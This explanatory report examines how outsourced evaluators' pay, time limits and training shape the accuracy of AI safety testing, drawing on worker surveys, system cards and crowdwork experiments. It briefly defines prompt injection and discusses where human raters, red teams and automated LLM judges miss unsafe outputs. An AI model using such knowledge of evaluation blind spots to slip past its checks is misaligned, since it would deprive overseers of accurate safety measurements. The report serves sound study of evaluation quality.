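# Outsourced labor contracts and the quality of AI safety evaluations

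## Who tests AI models under contract

Companies that develop AI models pay outside workers to test the models. These workers check a model's answers for factual errors and violations of the developer's safety rules, compare competing answers to the same question, or try to provoke the model into behaving badly. The developer rarely employs them directly and instead buys their work from a vendor, which may be an outsourcing firm with its own staff or an online platform that passes tasks to independent contractors. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the research organization SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 such vendors supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva used only public documents, so the true number is probably higher.

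Job titles vary (search quality rater, AI trainer, LLM evaluator, internet safety evaluator), so "evaluator" here means anyone paid to judge or test a model's behavior. The client is the developer that orders the work and writes or approves its rules. A failure is an output that breaks those rules or is harmfully wrong. An evaluator's contract typically fixes the pay, the time for each task, the standard of work the vendor expects and what the evaluator may tell others. None of these terms is about safety as such, but the client learns of a failure through testing only if someone notices it, records it and reports it, and each step can take the evaluator time or carry some risk.

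### Kinds of evaluation work

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints an investigation by the Guardian reporter Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a vendor that supplies evaluators to Google. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, rates the output of Google's Gemini models against Google's written rules on what a model may not produce, and flags violent and sexually explicit text. Another receives a prompt with two answers, picks the one that fits the guidelines better and marks any violations. She also checks whether answers are true and cite accurate sources. She is sometimes told to try to stump the model.

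That last task is a mild form of red teaming, deliberately trying to make a model fail in order to find its weaknesses. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of what developers disclose about their AI agents, quotes Google as saying that "external raters" red-team the Gemini app alongside the company's own trust and safety teams. Expert review demands far more knowledge. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its report on how it tested the models, describes panels of specialists and non-specialists, some from outside the company. They tested the model with questions about making biological and chemical weapons and used standard rubrics to score how much help it gave.

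Raters can overlook a failure in the output they are shown, and red teamers can also miss one by never testing for it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. One oversaw a system that writes comments under social media posts. Each of the four people on the team watched for an assigned set of keywords, and their discussions kept to those keywords. Nobody on the team was assigned to look for harms that whoever wrote the list had not thought of.

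### From one answer to a published figure

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a case from Cynet, a staffing firm that supplies workers to GlobalLogic. An evaluator there came across a model answer that recommended ginkgo for controlling tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, and called the claim "completely false". An answer like this must still go through several steps before it counts toward a published rate of harmful medical advice.

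Testers can assess an answer only if a prompt elicits it, and the client chooses the prompts. If none of them asks about movement disorders, the testers won't see how the model answers such questions. For the main benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company chose real conversations of a kind that its existing models were not yet handling well. This makes the test hard, but the company warns that the results don't estimate error rates in ordinary use.

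Next, an evaluator has to notice the problem. The answer is fluent, ginkgo is a familiar supplement, and the evaluator may have ten minutes (Sawyer's time limit) and no medical training. If the evaluator passes the answer, the failure goes unrecorded.

An evaluator who notices a failure still has to record it, which can mean choosing a category, writing a justification and running over the allotted time. The client also decides what counts as a violation, so its rules can prevent the evaluator from reporting the failure. In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave its raters new guidelines, which the Guardian saw. Under them, hate speech or sexually explicit material in an answer did not count as a safety violation if the model was only repeating the user's input, so an evaluator who considered a repeated slur a failure could not report it as a violation. Google replied that its policies on hate speech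 had not changed.

After an evaluator flags an answer, the flag may still be dropped before the results reach the client. A second evaluator may rate the answer differently and the two may agree to pass it, or someone at the vendor may overrule the flag.

At the end, the client divides the number of flagged answers by the number tested, perhaps after reviewing the flags. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes such a review. Staff checked content that automated tests had flagged and found that it was overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. Because this kind of review covers only flagged answers, it can remove failures from the count but can't add those that nobody flagged.

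The public sees even less detail. Google DeepMind reports that results on its main text safety test worsened by 1.17 percentage points from the previous model, but it does not give the underlying rate. OpenAI publishes a "safe completion rate", the share of responses that its policies do not disallow, but cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and test sets change. Readers cannot tell from a published rate alone whether the evaluator missed the ginkgo answer, saw it and chose not to report it, or reported it to a vendor that left it out.

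### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

Many ratings are used to train a model and never go into a safety report. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, the evaluator's choice between two answers is used to push the model toward the kind of answer people preferred. Other ratings only measure a model. The task on the screen can be identical, and the evaluator may not know whether a rating will train the model or only measure it. "We had no idea where it was going," one GlobalLogic worker says in the article that Casilli reprints.

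Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems are working, but that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google gave an earlier version of this statement to the news site TechCrunch in December 2024. That version, which Android Authority quotes, mentions only algorithms, not models.

The word "directly" leaves open the possibility of indirect use. Hobo Web, a search consultant's site, quotes a document from the US antitrust case against Google that lists "scoring of web pages by human raters" among the data behind RankEmbed, a search-ranking model. That concerns web search and is not evidence that ratings of Gemini's answers go into Gemini. For its generative models, Google writes in its developer documentation that only "high-level insights" from its assurance evaluations, a standardized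 set of safety tests, go back into training. Such a limit makes sense because a model trained on the test can score well without being any safer. Anthropic states no such limit when it describes its platform workers, who according to the Fable 5.1 card "help improve our models" through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

A failure that evaluators miss during measurement makes the reported failure rate too low. If they miss it during training, they reward the bad answer, and the model may well produce more like it. When equally hurried evaluators do both jobs, training leaves in place the kind of failure that the later measurement is also likely to miss.

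### Employees, platform contractors and specialist testers

Outsourcing firms such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to the client. Their evaluators usually have an hourly wage, a supervisor and time targets. GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, started with 25 "super raters" for Google in 2023 and expanded the group to almost 2,000. Workers say layoffs in 2025 cut its whole rating workforce to roughly 1,500. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters. Two evaluators on the same Google project can have different employers and terms, because some work for staffing firms instead of GlobalLogic. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, at least seven such firms supply workers, often as temps without paid holidays or as contractors without even sick pay.

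Evaluators on platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI are usually independent contractors. They are paid by the task or project and, as Silva points out, only if the client approves the work. In the United States, contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation insurance. Scale AI told SOMO that its contributors choose when and how much they work, and that it has guardrails to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

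Specialist testing organizations sell results more than hours of work. OpenAI had one of them, Gray Swan, test GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a job. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. Testers are usually hired for a project, and the client decides what access they get. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house but gives outside evaluators versions of a model with its safety training, without it, or both, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. Anthropic also names the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among its independent testers. Both are government bodies whose budgets do not depend on pleasing a developer.

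A commercial red-teaming firm has less freedom. A member of a six-person team at one told Ren and colleagues that his team had generated fake weather-disaster stories. Leadership at first saw promotional value in them, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. This is one man's account, and it does not make clear whose leadership gave the order, but in his telling the team's specialist skill did not protect the test from the people with authority over it.

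### Pay and waiting time in the United States

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them at length. The median wage was $15 an hour, based on the pay of 137 workers. At the median of 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 a year. Median hourly pay was $14.60 for part-time employees, who made up 45% of the sample, $21.00 for full-time employees, and $20.50 for independent contractors. The report gives the contractors' share of the sample as 19% in one passage and 23% in another.

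Of the survey's respondents, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. The report does not show how these answers overlap, but if the same people answered both questions, at least 36% of them waited at least three hours a week without pay. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours a week lower the effective hourly rate from $15 to about $11.76. Respondents also complained about short time allowances and poor training.

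The sample clearly tilts toward workers with a grievance, who are more likely to hear of such a survey and to finish it. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members and then spread it through social media and worker networks while the union was campaigning over pay at GlobalLogic, one of the vendors with the most respondents. Not every respondent tests models for safety, since the job titles include content writers and data aggregators. A random sample would need a list of the workforce, and even the size of the workforce isn't public. The wage figures are more reliable than the rest, because people generally know their hourly rate and the starting wages at GlobalLogic fall in the same range. The share of all US evaluators who wait without pay could be much lower or higher than the survey found.

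### Automated judges and the labels behind them

Automated judges, which are language models instructed to grade another model's outputs, already do much of the rating work. As of late 2026, these judges produce many of the safety figures that large developers publish. Google DeepMind states that the development results in its August 2026 card come from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming". Google (2025) describes "autoraters" that streamline both evaluation and labeling. Red teaming has been automated more slowly. Of the 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but would not rely on the ones they had. OpenAI has since gone further, using attacker models to write the fixed set of adversarial prompts in its GPT-6 Astra tests. People still do specialist red teaming, sit on expert panels and review flagged outputs, and Anthropic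 still buys safety evaluation from data work platforms.

In two studies, LLM judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two judges and three people score 80 samples for severity. When scoring the models' reasoning, a judge and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for two people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between judge and human and 88.9% between humans. High agreement can still hide a shared blind spot, since a judge and a hurried evaluator may both pass the same flawed answer. Judges are also weak in some areas where mistakes have serious consequences. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.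 When OpenAI investigated a low score for one version of GPT-5.2, it found that some of the apparent errors were the grader's.

Finding such errors requires human labels, and two rates describe them better than overall agreement does. The detection rate is the share of real failures that an evaluator, human or automated, reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the evaluator reports as failures. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the numbers for a judge based on GPT-4o-mini. People labeled 200 responses, 112 as unsafe and 88 as safe. The judge caught 99 of the 112 unsafe responses, a detection rate of 88%, and wrongly flagged one of the 88 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, but that figure does not show that 13 of its 14 errors were missed unsafe responses.

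The 88% detection rate overstates how well the judge would do in most testing, where safe verdicts far outnumber unsafe ones. The researchers had picked 100 responses that the judge called unsafe and 100 that it called safe. Suppose it instead flags 100 responses out of 1,000 and errs at the same rates. About 99 of the flagged responses are unsafe, but so are 13% of the 900 it passed, or 117. The judge has then detected 99 of 216 unsafe responses, or 46%. The 13% comes from only 100 human labels, so a few careless ones would shift the result considerably.

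## Paying by the task, by the hour and by accuracy

How carefully people label depends partly on how much they lose in earnings by taking care, which their contract determines. Under a piece rate, an evaluator earns a fixed amount for each completed task, however long it takes. Hourly pay depends only on the time worked. An accuracy bonus is added to either one if enough of the evaluator's answers match those the client considers correct.

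### Six careful minutes or two quick ones

In an invented example, an evaluator is paid $1.50 for each model answer they check against the client's rules. A careful review takes six minutes and finds 90% of failures, while a quick one takes two minutes and finds 50%. An evaluator therefore earns $15 an hour for ten careful reviews or $45 for thirty quick ones.

Suppose the client orders reviews of 1,000 answers, 100 of which are failures, and nobody raises a false alarm. Careful evaluators report 90 failures and quick ones report 50, so the client records a failure rate of 9% or 5% when the true rate is 10%. The client pays $1,500 in either case and cannot tell from the results which kind of review it bought.

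Hourly pay removes the evaluator's reward for hurrying, since both evaluators earn the same $15 an hour. But careful work earns nothing extra, and someone who skims ten answers in twenty minutes and idles for the other forty loses no pay if nobody checks. The savings from speed now go to whoever pays for the hours. Careful review of the 1,000 answers takes 100 hours and costs $1,500, while quick review takes about 33 hours and costs $500. Quick review looks like better value, at $10 per failure found against $16.67, and each of the 40 additional failures that careful review finds costs $25. A vendor that charges the client by the task and pays its staff by the hour keeps the $1,000 difference, so it has a good reason to press them for speed.

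An accuracy bonus rewards care only if careless evaluators don't get it. In this batch the careful evaluator is right about 99% of the answers, the quick one about 95%, and someone who passes everything unread about 90%, so all three would earn a bonus for 85% overall accuracy. To reward care, the bonus would have to depend on the detection rate, which the client can calculate only for answers it already knows to be failures. The quick evaluator also earns $240 more than the careful one over an eight-hour shift. For careful work to pay better, the bonus would have to exceed that amount, which is twice what the careful evaluator earns from the tasks themselves.

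The gap of $30 an hour exists only if another task is always waiting, but the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed commonly had to wait for tasks. Someone who gets only ten tasks in a day earns $15 at either speed, and working faster just saves forty minutes. Working faster does raise earnings when evaluators draw tasks from a shared pool. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a worker in Portugal described getting tasks on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, as a race.

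### When the contract measures only volume

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a general economic model of this problem, in which a worker divides effort between two activities and the employer can measure only one of them. Its examples include teachers, whose students' test scores measure basic skills but not curiosity, and builders, whose punctuality is easier to measure than their attention to detail.

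In the model, the worker divides time between two equally tiring activities, only one of which is measured. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate, α, multiplied by measured performance. If α is above zero, the worker spends all their time on the measured activity, because only that time raises the wage. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, the employer then gets nothing of value. If α is zero, the worker earns the same however the time is divided and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. The best contract for such a job is therefore a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of output and the worker doesn't mind risk.

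Some piece pay can make sense in a less extreme version of the model. In simplified notation, the best rate is proportional to V − kQ, where V is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, Q is the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. For an evaluator, finishing tasks is measured effort, while rereading an answer or looking up a claim is unmeasured. Time spent on one is unavailable for the other, so k is probably high, and a piece rate makes sense only if the client values the extra volume more than the care it displaces. That can be true of a first pass through thousands of easy answers, since even the quick review in the example finds half the failures.

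The case for a fixed wage depends on workers making some effort without an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and need money only to do more than that. This is plausible for a specialist on an interesting red-teaming project, but less so for someone in the eighth hour of rating violent text. If that person would rather do nothing, they will rate little text on a fixed wage and take little care over it.

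The same model implies that employers do better to split jobs by how easily they can measure the work. One worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives, and another does the rest for steadier pay. For instance, a client could pay by the piece for checking whether a cited link opens and by the hour for judging whether the advice on the page is dangerous. This would not work where one evaluator has to do both tasks to reach a verdict.

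### Why piece rates worked for windshields

The best-known success of piece rates comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, which used to pay its installers by the hour. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, Hall, Lazear and Madigan quote the chief executive's complaint that installers spent only two and a half hours of an eight-hour day putting in windshields, though he didn't count travel time. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved them to a piece rate that averaged $20 per installation, and guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose piece earnings came to less.

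*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44% after glass installers moved to a piece rate. Lazear's 1996 working paper of the same title, which covers 3,707 installers over 19 months, gives a rise of 36% overall and 20% for the same installer before and after the change. (The working paper treats differences in logarithms as percentages. Converted exactly, its 36% becomes 43%.) So roughly half of the gain came from the same people installing more glass. Much of the rest came from changes in who worked there, because the piece rate suited fast installers, who were more likely to stay.

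The risk to quality was limited because bad installations soon showed up as broken windshields and the company could easily identify the installer. That person had to buy the replacement glass and redo the job unpaid before taking any paying work. Lazear also describes an arrangement in which a random worker in the same shop did the repair unpaid. Colleagues knew whose mistake they were fixing and put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs.

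A missed failure in a safety evaluation is harder to notice and trace than a broken windshield. If an evaluator passes the ginkgo answer, a patient who follows the advice may never learn that it was wrong and has no way to find the evaluator. By then, the client may have merged the rating with thousands of others. Hidden check questions let the client catch errors on a small share of tasks and penalize the evaluators who make them. The other tasks lack the main condition that protected quality at Safelite, where faulty work could be traced to the installer. Lazear thought the case for piece rates was unusually strong at Safelite and warned against concluding that every firm should adopt them.

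### What bonuses and higher pay do to accuracy

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) directly compared payment by the task with payment by time. Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at graphs of starlight and marked dips that might come from a planet passing in front of the star. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained artificial dips, so the researchers could count both misses and false alarms. The task resembles safety testing, where most answers are fine and the evaluator looks for the few that are not.

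Some workers earned a fixed sum per graph, some were paid for their time, and others were paid for each dip they marked, which is close to paying evaluators per failure found. None of the schemes based pay on accuracy. The researchers expected workers to abuse each scheme in a different way, so they required at least five seconds per graph, ended a session after three minutes of inactivity and allowed no more than eight marks per graph. Total pay was about the same under all the schemes, but the quality of the work and the time spent on it differed significantly. Mao and colleagues conclude that a requester with a fixed budget can trade accuracy for speed by changing how it pays.

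Mason and Watts (2009) paid Mechanical Turk workers different rates to put images in order or find words in a jumble of letters, and let them stop whenever they liked. Workers who earned more per task did more tasks, but did them no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that higher pay also raised what workers thought the work was worth, so they felt no better paid. Paying only for a completed bundle of tasks produced better work for less money than paying for each task.

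By contrast, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that extra pay improved quality. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling errors for a base payment of $0.50. One group could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, and this group found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. A group that received the extra dollar unconditionally did just as well, which contradicts the idea that higher pay increases only volume. Because not everyone earned the conditional bonus, average pay with it was $0.97 instead of $1.50.

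The researchers suspected that workers were afraid of losing their base pay, since a requester on Mechanical Turk can reject work and pay nothing. To test this, they promised some workers the $0.50 for finding a single error. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer errors than those who had no such promise. Ho and colleagues therefore model a worker who chooses the quality of work, q, that maximizes

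p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q).

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort that quality q requires. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of getting each payment. More money improves the work only if the worker believes that better work makes the payment more likely. This may explain why higher pay didn't improve the work in Mason and Watts's experiment, where the instructions could have shown people how much work was enough. In a safety evaluation, if nobody will ever discover a missed failure, looking harder for it doesn't change either probability, so a larger p or b gives the evaluator no reason to look harder.

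The size of the bonus explains some of the other conflicting results. In another proofreading experiment, a five-cent bonus on the $0.50 base made no visible difference, but workers found 1.4 more errors for each additional dollar of bonus. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 incentive schemes. Horton and Shaw's slides, *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, list some of them, including warnings that someone would review the answers, appeals to do the right thing, team rewards and fines for mistakes. Most of the schemes made little difference, but the bonuses were only three cents on a base of 30 cents. A larger experiment with 2,784 people, discussed with the costs of reporting a failure, also found no effect of bonuses.

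Two of the 14 schemes did stand out, adding almost half a correct answer to the average of 2.08 for workers without any incentive, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One fined workers for disagreeing with others. The other paid them partly for predicting what others would answer. Copying the fine is risky for a client, because if most evaluators pass the ginkgo answer, the one who catches the mistake disagrees with them and loses money. Paying for predictions is less risky, because an evaluator can report the mistake and still correctly predict that most colleagues will miss it.

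Money also does little when more effort would not help. Ho and colleagues used the time people spent as a rough measure of effort. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. Workers who spent longer were also more accurate at spotting differences between pairs of images, and bonuses improved performance on both tasks. In two transcription tasks, spending longer was not associated with greater accuracy, and bonuses had no clear effect. Workers copying out handwriting already got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room to improve. Those transcribing speech in heavy accents got only 75.4% right, so they had plenty of room to improve but apparently lacked the ability. People who mishear a word often don't realize it, so they don't know where to apply more effort.

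Evaluators do all these kinds of work. Finding a slur in a long answer is like proofreading, since a second reading may well turn it up. Anyone can spot an openly violent threat at once. The ginkgo answer is more like the accented speech, because rereading it doesn't supply the missing medical knowledge, though time to look up the claim might. A bonus for accuracy would mostly help with failures like the missed slur. Ho and colleagues suggest first running a simple pilot, in which the requester pays a few workers a fixed amount and checks whether those who take longer do better. A client could run this pilot separately for each category of harm, using answers that experts have already labeled.

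Clear instructions can improve accuracy more than a bonus does. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to judge from images whether each of 100 building entrances was accessible to wheelchair users. A third got exact rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Another third got incomplete rules, and the rest got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Accuracy was 85.6% with the exact rules and 74.9% with the general standard. It was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it, and the bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the exact rules. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image.

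The bonus's design may explain part of its small effect. Someone who is right 78% of the time already has about a 62% chance of getting at least eight of ten answers right. Improving to 80% raises that chance to 68%, which is worth an extra 18 pence on average. How generous the bonus was is also unclear, because the paper describes the £4.50 base pay both as a payment for the whole study, which would make the bonus two-thirds of base pay, and as an hourly rate. The work took less than five minutes on average, so at an hourly rate the bonus would be more than eight times base pay.

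For safety evaluation, the results by type of entrance are more useful than overall accuracy. If an entrance with a barrier is treated as a failure, people with the general standard detected 60% of the failures and people with the exact rules detected 76%. Both groups did better on accessible entrances, so people were more likely to miss a barrier than to report one that wasn't there. The group with the exact rules did better partly because the researchers had used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. A client that writes the safety rules and grades evaluators against them does the same thing. Clear rules will bring the evaluators' judgments closer to the client's, but they won't help anyone find a harm that the rules leave out.

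All of these experiments used short tasks with answers that the researchers could check. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments Using Crowdsourced Online Samples* notes that in the wider literature, too, the studies in which pay changed the quality of work had objective criteria for judging it. Many safety judgments have no answer that can be checked in this way, so the experiments are better evidence about clear violations than about borderline ones. They also provide little evidence about how a bonus works after months on the same job.

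The objection that higher pay increases volume but not accuracy is still largely right about piece rates. Doubling the rate in the example to $3 raises careful earnings to $30 an hour and quick earnings to $90, so the extra pay for hurrying doubles too. But a higher rate also lets people afford to be careful, because an evaluator who needs $20 an hour to pay the rent can earn it by reviewing carefully at $3 a task but not at $1.50.

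Higher pay can also change who does the work. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned workers to pay levels to rule this out. That suited their question, but it excluded one of the main reasons to pay more. At Safelite, a good part of the gain came from changes in which workers stayed and which joined. For a mistake like the ginkgo answer, better pay probably helps most by attracting someone who knows the medicine.

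### Unpaid training and withheld pay

Workers often earn less than the advertised rate. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom wrote prompts for language models or rated the answers. One of them, a doctoral student in Brighton called John, did about 36 hours of paid work in three months at $15 an hour and another 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned at most $11.25 an hour overall. Counting all their unpaid time, other Outlier workers put their hourly earnings at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are the workers' own estimates, but they are hard to reconcile with Scale AI's assurance to SOMO about minimum wages. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

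Knowing the rules helped most in the experiment with building entrances, but unpaid training discourages evaluators from learning them. An evaluator who spends an extra hour studying new safety guidelines gives up an hour of paid work and may get nothing for it. John once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started, and it would be sensible for an evaluator with that experience to skim the next set of guidelines.

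Some Outlier projects also cut the rate once a task runs over its allotted time, and pay nothing if the worker hasn't finished after a further period. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, could not find the other, and faced no pay when the time ran out. Rules like this make it financially risky to work on a difficult answer, so the evaluator does best to abandon it early or submit whatever the system will accept.

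Other workers finish the job and still don't get paid. One in India compared pairs of model answers for about five hours a day over three days and expected $20 to $30. Outlier suspended the worker's account for an unspecified breach of policy and, the worker says, paid nothing. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes a woman in Caracas who labels data for Remotasks, another Scale AI platform. She can work for hours and earn nothing if her work gets poor reviews. Half of the 30 Latin American annotators in Mushro's survey said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently. The survey was very small, and workers recruited some of the respondents by passing it on to people they knew. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, a data company.

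It is hard to say how common these practices are. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them unpaid, but the study was not specifically about safety evaluators. In a lawsuit filed in California in December 2024, former contractor Steve McKinney alleged that Scale AI had promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. His complaint also alleges unpaid training and overtime. These allegations match what AlgorithmWatch heard from workers in several countries.

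The proofreading experiment gives some evidence that the threat of withholding pay keeps people careful, since workers who were sure of their money found fewer errors. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew where each one was, while a vendor's reviewer usually has no such list. The reviewer will notice a report that looks wrong much more readily than a failure that nobody reported, so an evaluator who fears losing the fee may find it safer to pass a doubtful answer. And when a platform rejects work for reasons unrelated to its quality, the careful evaluator in the example loses pay for six minutes of work on each rejected task, and the quick one for two.

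## Quotas, timers and skipped tasks

Evaluators paid by the hour don't earn more by hurrying, but a vendor can still pressure them to hurry with a quota or a task timer. A quota is a required number of tasks per hour, shift or week. A task timer sets the time allowed or expected for one task. An evaluator who falls behind either one may lose hours, access to tasks or the job, so spending longer on an answer can again reduce their income.

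Suppose a vendor pays $15 an hour and sets a quota of 20 answers an hour. The careful evaluator from the earlier example, who needs six minutes per answer and finds 90% of failures, can review only ten an hour. To reach 20, this evaluator can review five answers carefully and skim the other 15 in two minutes each, finding half of the failures among them. The overall detection rate falls to 60%. For the batch of 1,000 answers with 100 failures, the client records a failure rate of 6% instead of 9%, even though nobody earns more by working faster.

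A strict timer can do more harm than a quota that allows the same average time per task. Under the quota, an evaluator can save time on easy answers and spend it on a hard one. A three-minute limit on every task prevents a six-minute review even when an answer needs one.

Some vendors apparently tie pay directly to the timer. A TELUS Digital worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video, which might last three hours, broke the rules. Someone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five, so anyone who runs over the limit is effectively paid a piece rate. At $14 an hour, which another TELUS worker in the report earned, those ten minutes would pay $1.17, or $7 an hour.

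### Shrinking time limits for Gemini

The best-documented timers in AI evaluation are those of the GlobalLogic raters who assess Google's Gemini. One rater, quoted in the Guardian article that Casilli reprints, had 30 minutes for each task when she joined in early 2024 and 15 about six months later. Within those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each, and she began to doubt the quality of her work. Most people take about two minutes to read 500 words, so for a single answer, halving the limit cut the time left for checking and rating from about 28 minutes to 13.

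Her colleague Rebecca Jackson-Artis started that autumn with less than a week of training. She was told to put quality before quantity and not to worry about time. Within days, team leaders were asking why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later, she says, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was putting out. By then she was also entering information into the model, and one day she had to supply chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in.

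Other raters on Google projects had even less time. A worker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Another Digitive worker said the man in charge of rating projects for Google told staff at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". If that account is right, the time limit was set partly to win a contract.

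Raters could meet such limits by asking Gemini. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater, told the media outlet More Perfect Union that raters were instructed to do this when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on their own research. This is a poor way to check Gemini's answers, because a model that has made a mistake once may well repeat it when asked again, and the rater would then approve the error.

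These are workers' accounts, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian. In a statement to the newspaper, Google described the raters as its suppliers' employees but did not mention the timers.

### Three minutes for a Bard answer

Six contract workers for Google made similar complaints to Bloomberg in 2023 about Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Alba (2023) reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a quick web search, and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One example answer dated the Michael Jackson film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor error. That is reasonable for a film, but a quick search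 offers much less protection in another of the examples, which concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Three minutes may be enough to judge tone, but under the guidelines, raters also had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, so they were still responsible for catching a wrong dose.

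Ed Stackhouse, who rated Bard's answers for the vendor Appen, wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make the chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". He later said in a union press release, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), that raters often got two or three minutes for tasks that took ten to verify. An automated system could lock out anyone who was too slow, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Raters could release a task that allowed too little time, but releasing too many could also get them locked out. On this account, the safest response to a ten-minute task was to submit some rating within three minutes. Google disputed that an AI flagged workers for exceeding time targets and said that Appen handled all performance reviews.

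Stackhouse made his statement the same day eight members of Congress wrote to nine technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2023), they asked whether each company had a process for ensuring that the time per task was "sufficient from a product accuracy standpoint".

### Workers' views on time and training

Two years later, 69% of workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. More than half of this group, or over a third of the whole sample, felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. The sample leans toward workers with a grievance, and the survey measured how workers felt about the limits, not how accurate their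 work was. Still, workers did skip tasks, which is direct evidence that timers affect which tasks a given evaluator completes.

The survey's best-known figure on training, from its executive summary, is that 87% of respondents are "regularly assigned" tasks for which they lack adequate training. In the detailed results, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, while 13% said it never happened. The 87% therefore seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". If "regularly" means at least several times a week, the figure is 46%. Poor training makes a short timer worse, because an evaluator who is unsure of the rules has to spend part of the time looking them up.

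A timer can also affect which attacks red teamers try. A former Outlier worker described two-hour tasks to make a model misbehave. If the worker didn't succeed in time, the task expired and they earned nothing. This gives workers a reason to reuse attacks that usually succeed instead of trying new ones that may earn them nothing. Two hours of failed attacks is also some evidence that a model is robust, but the client's test results may never include it if the task expires without a submission.

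### Why annotators skip the ambiguous cases

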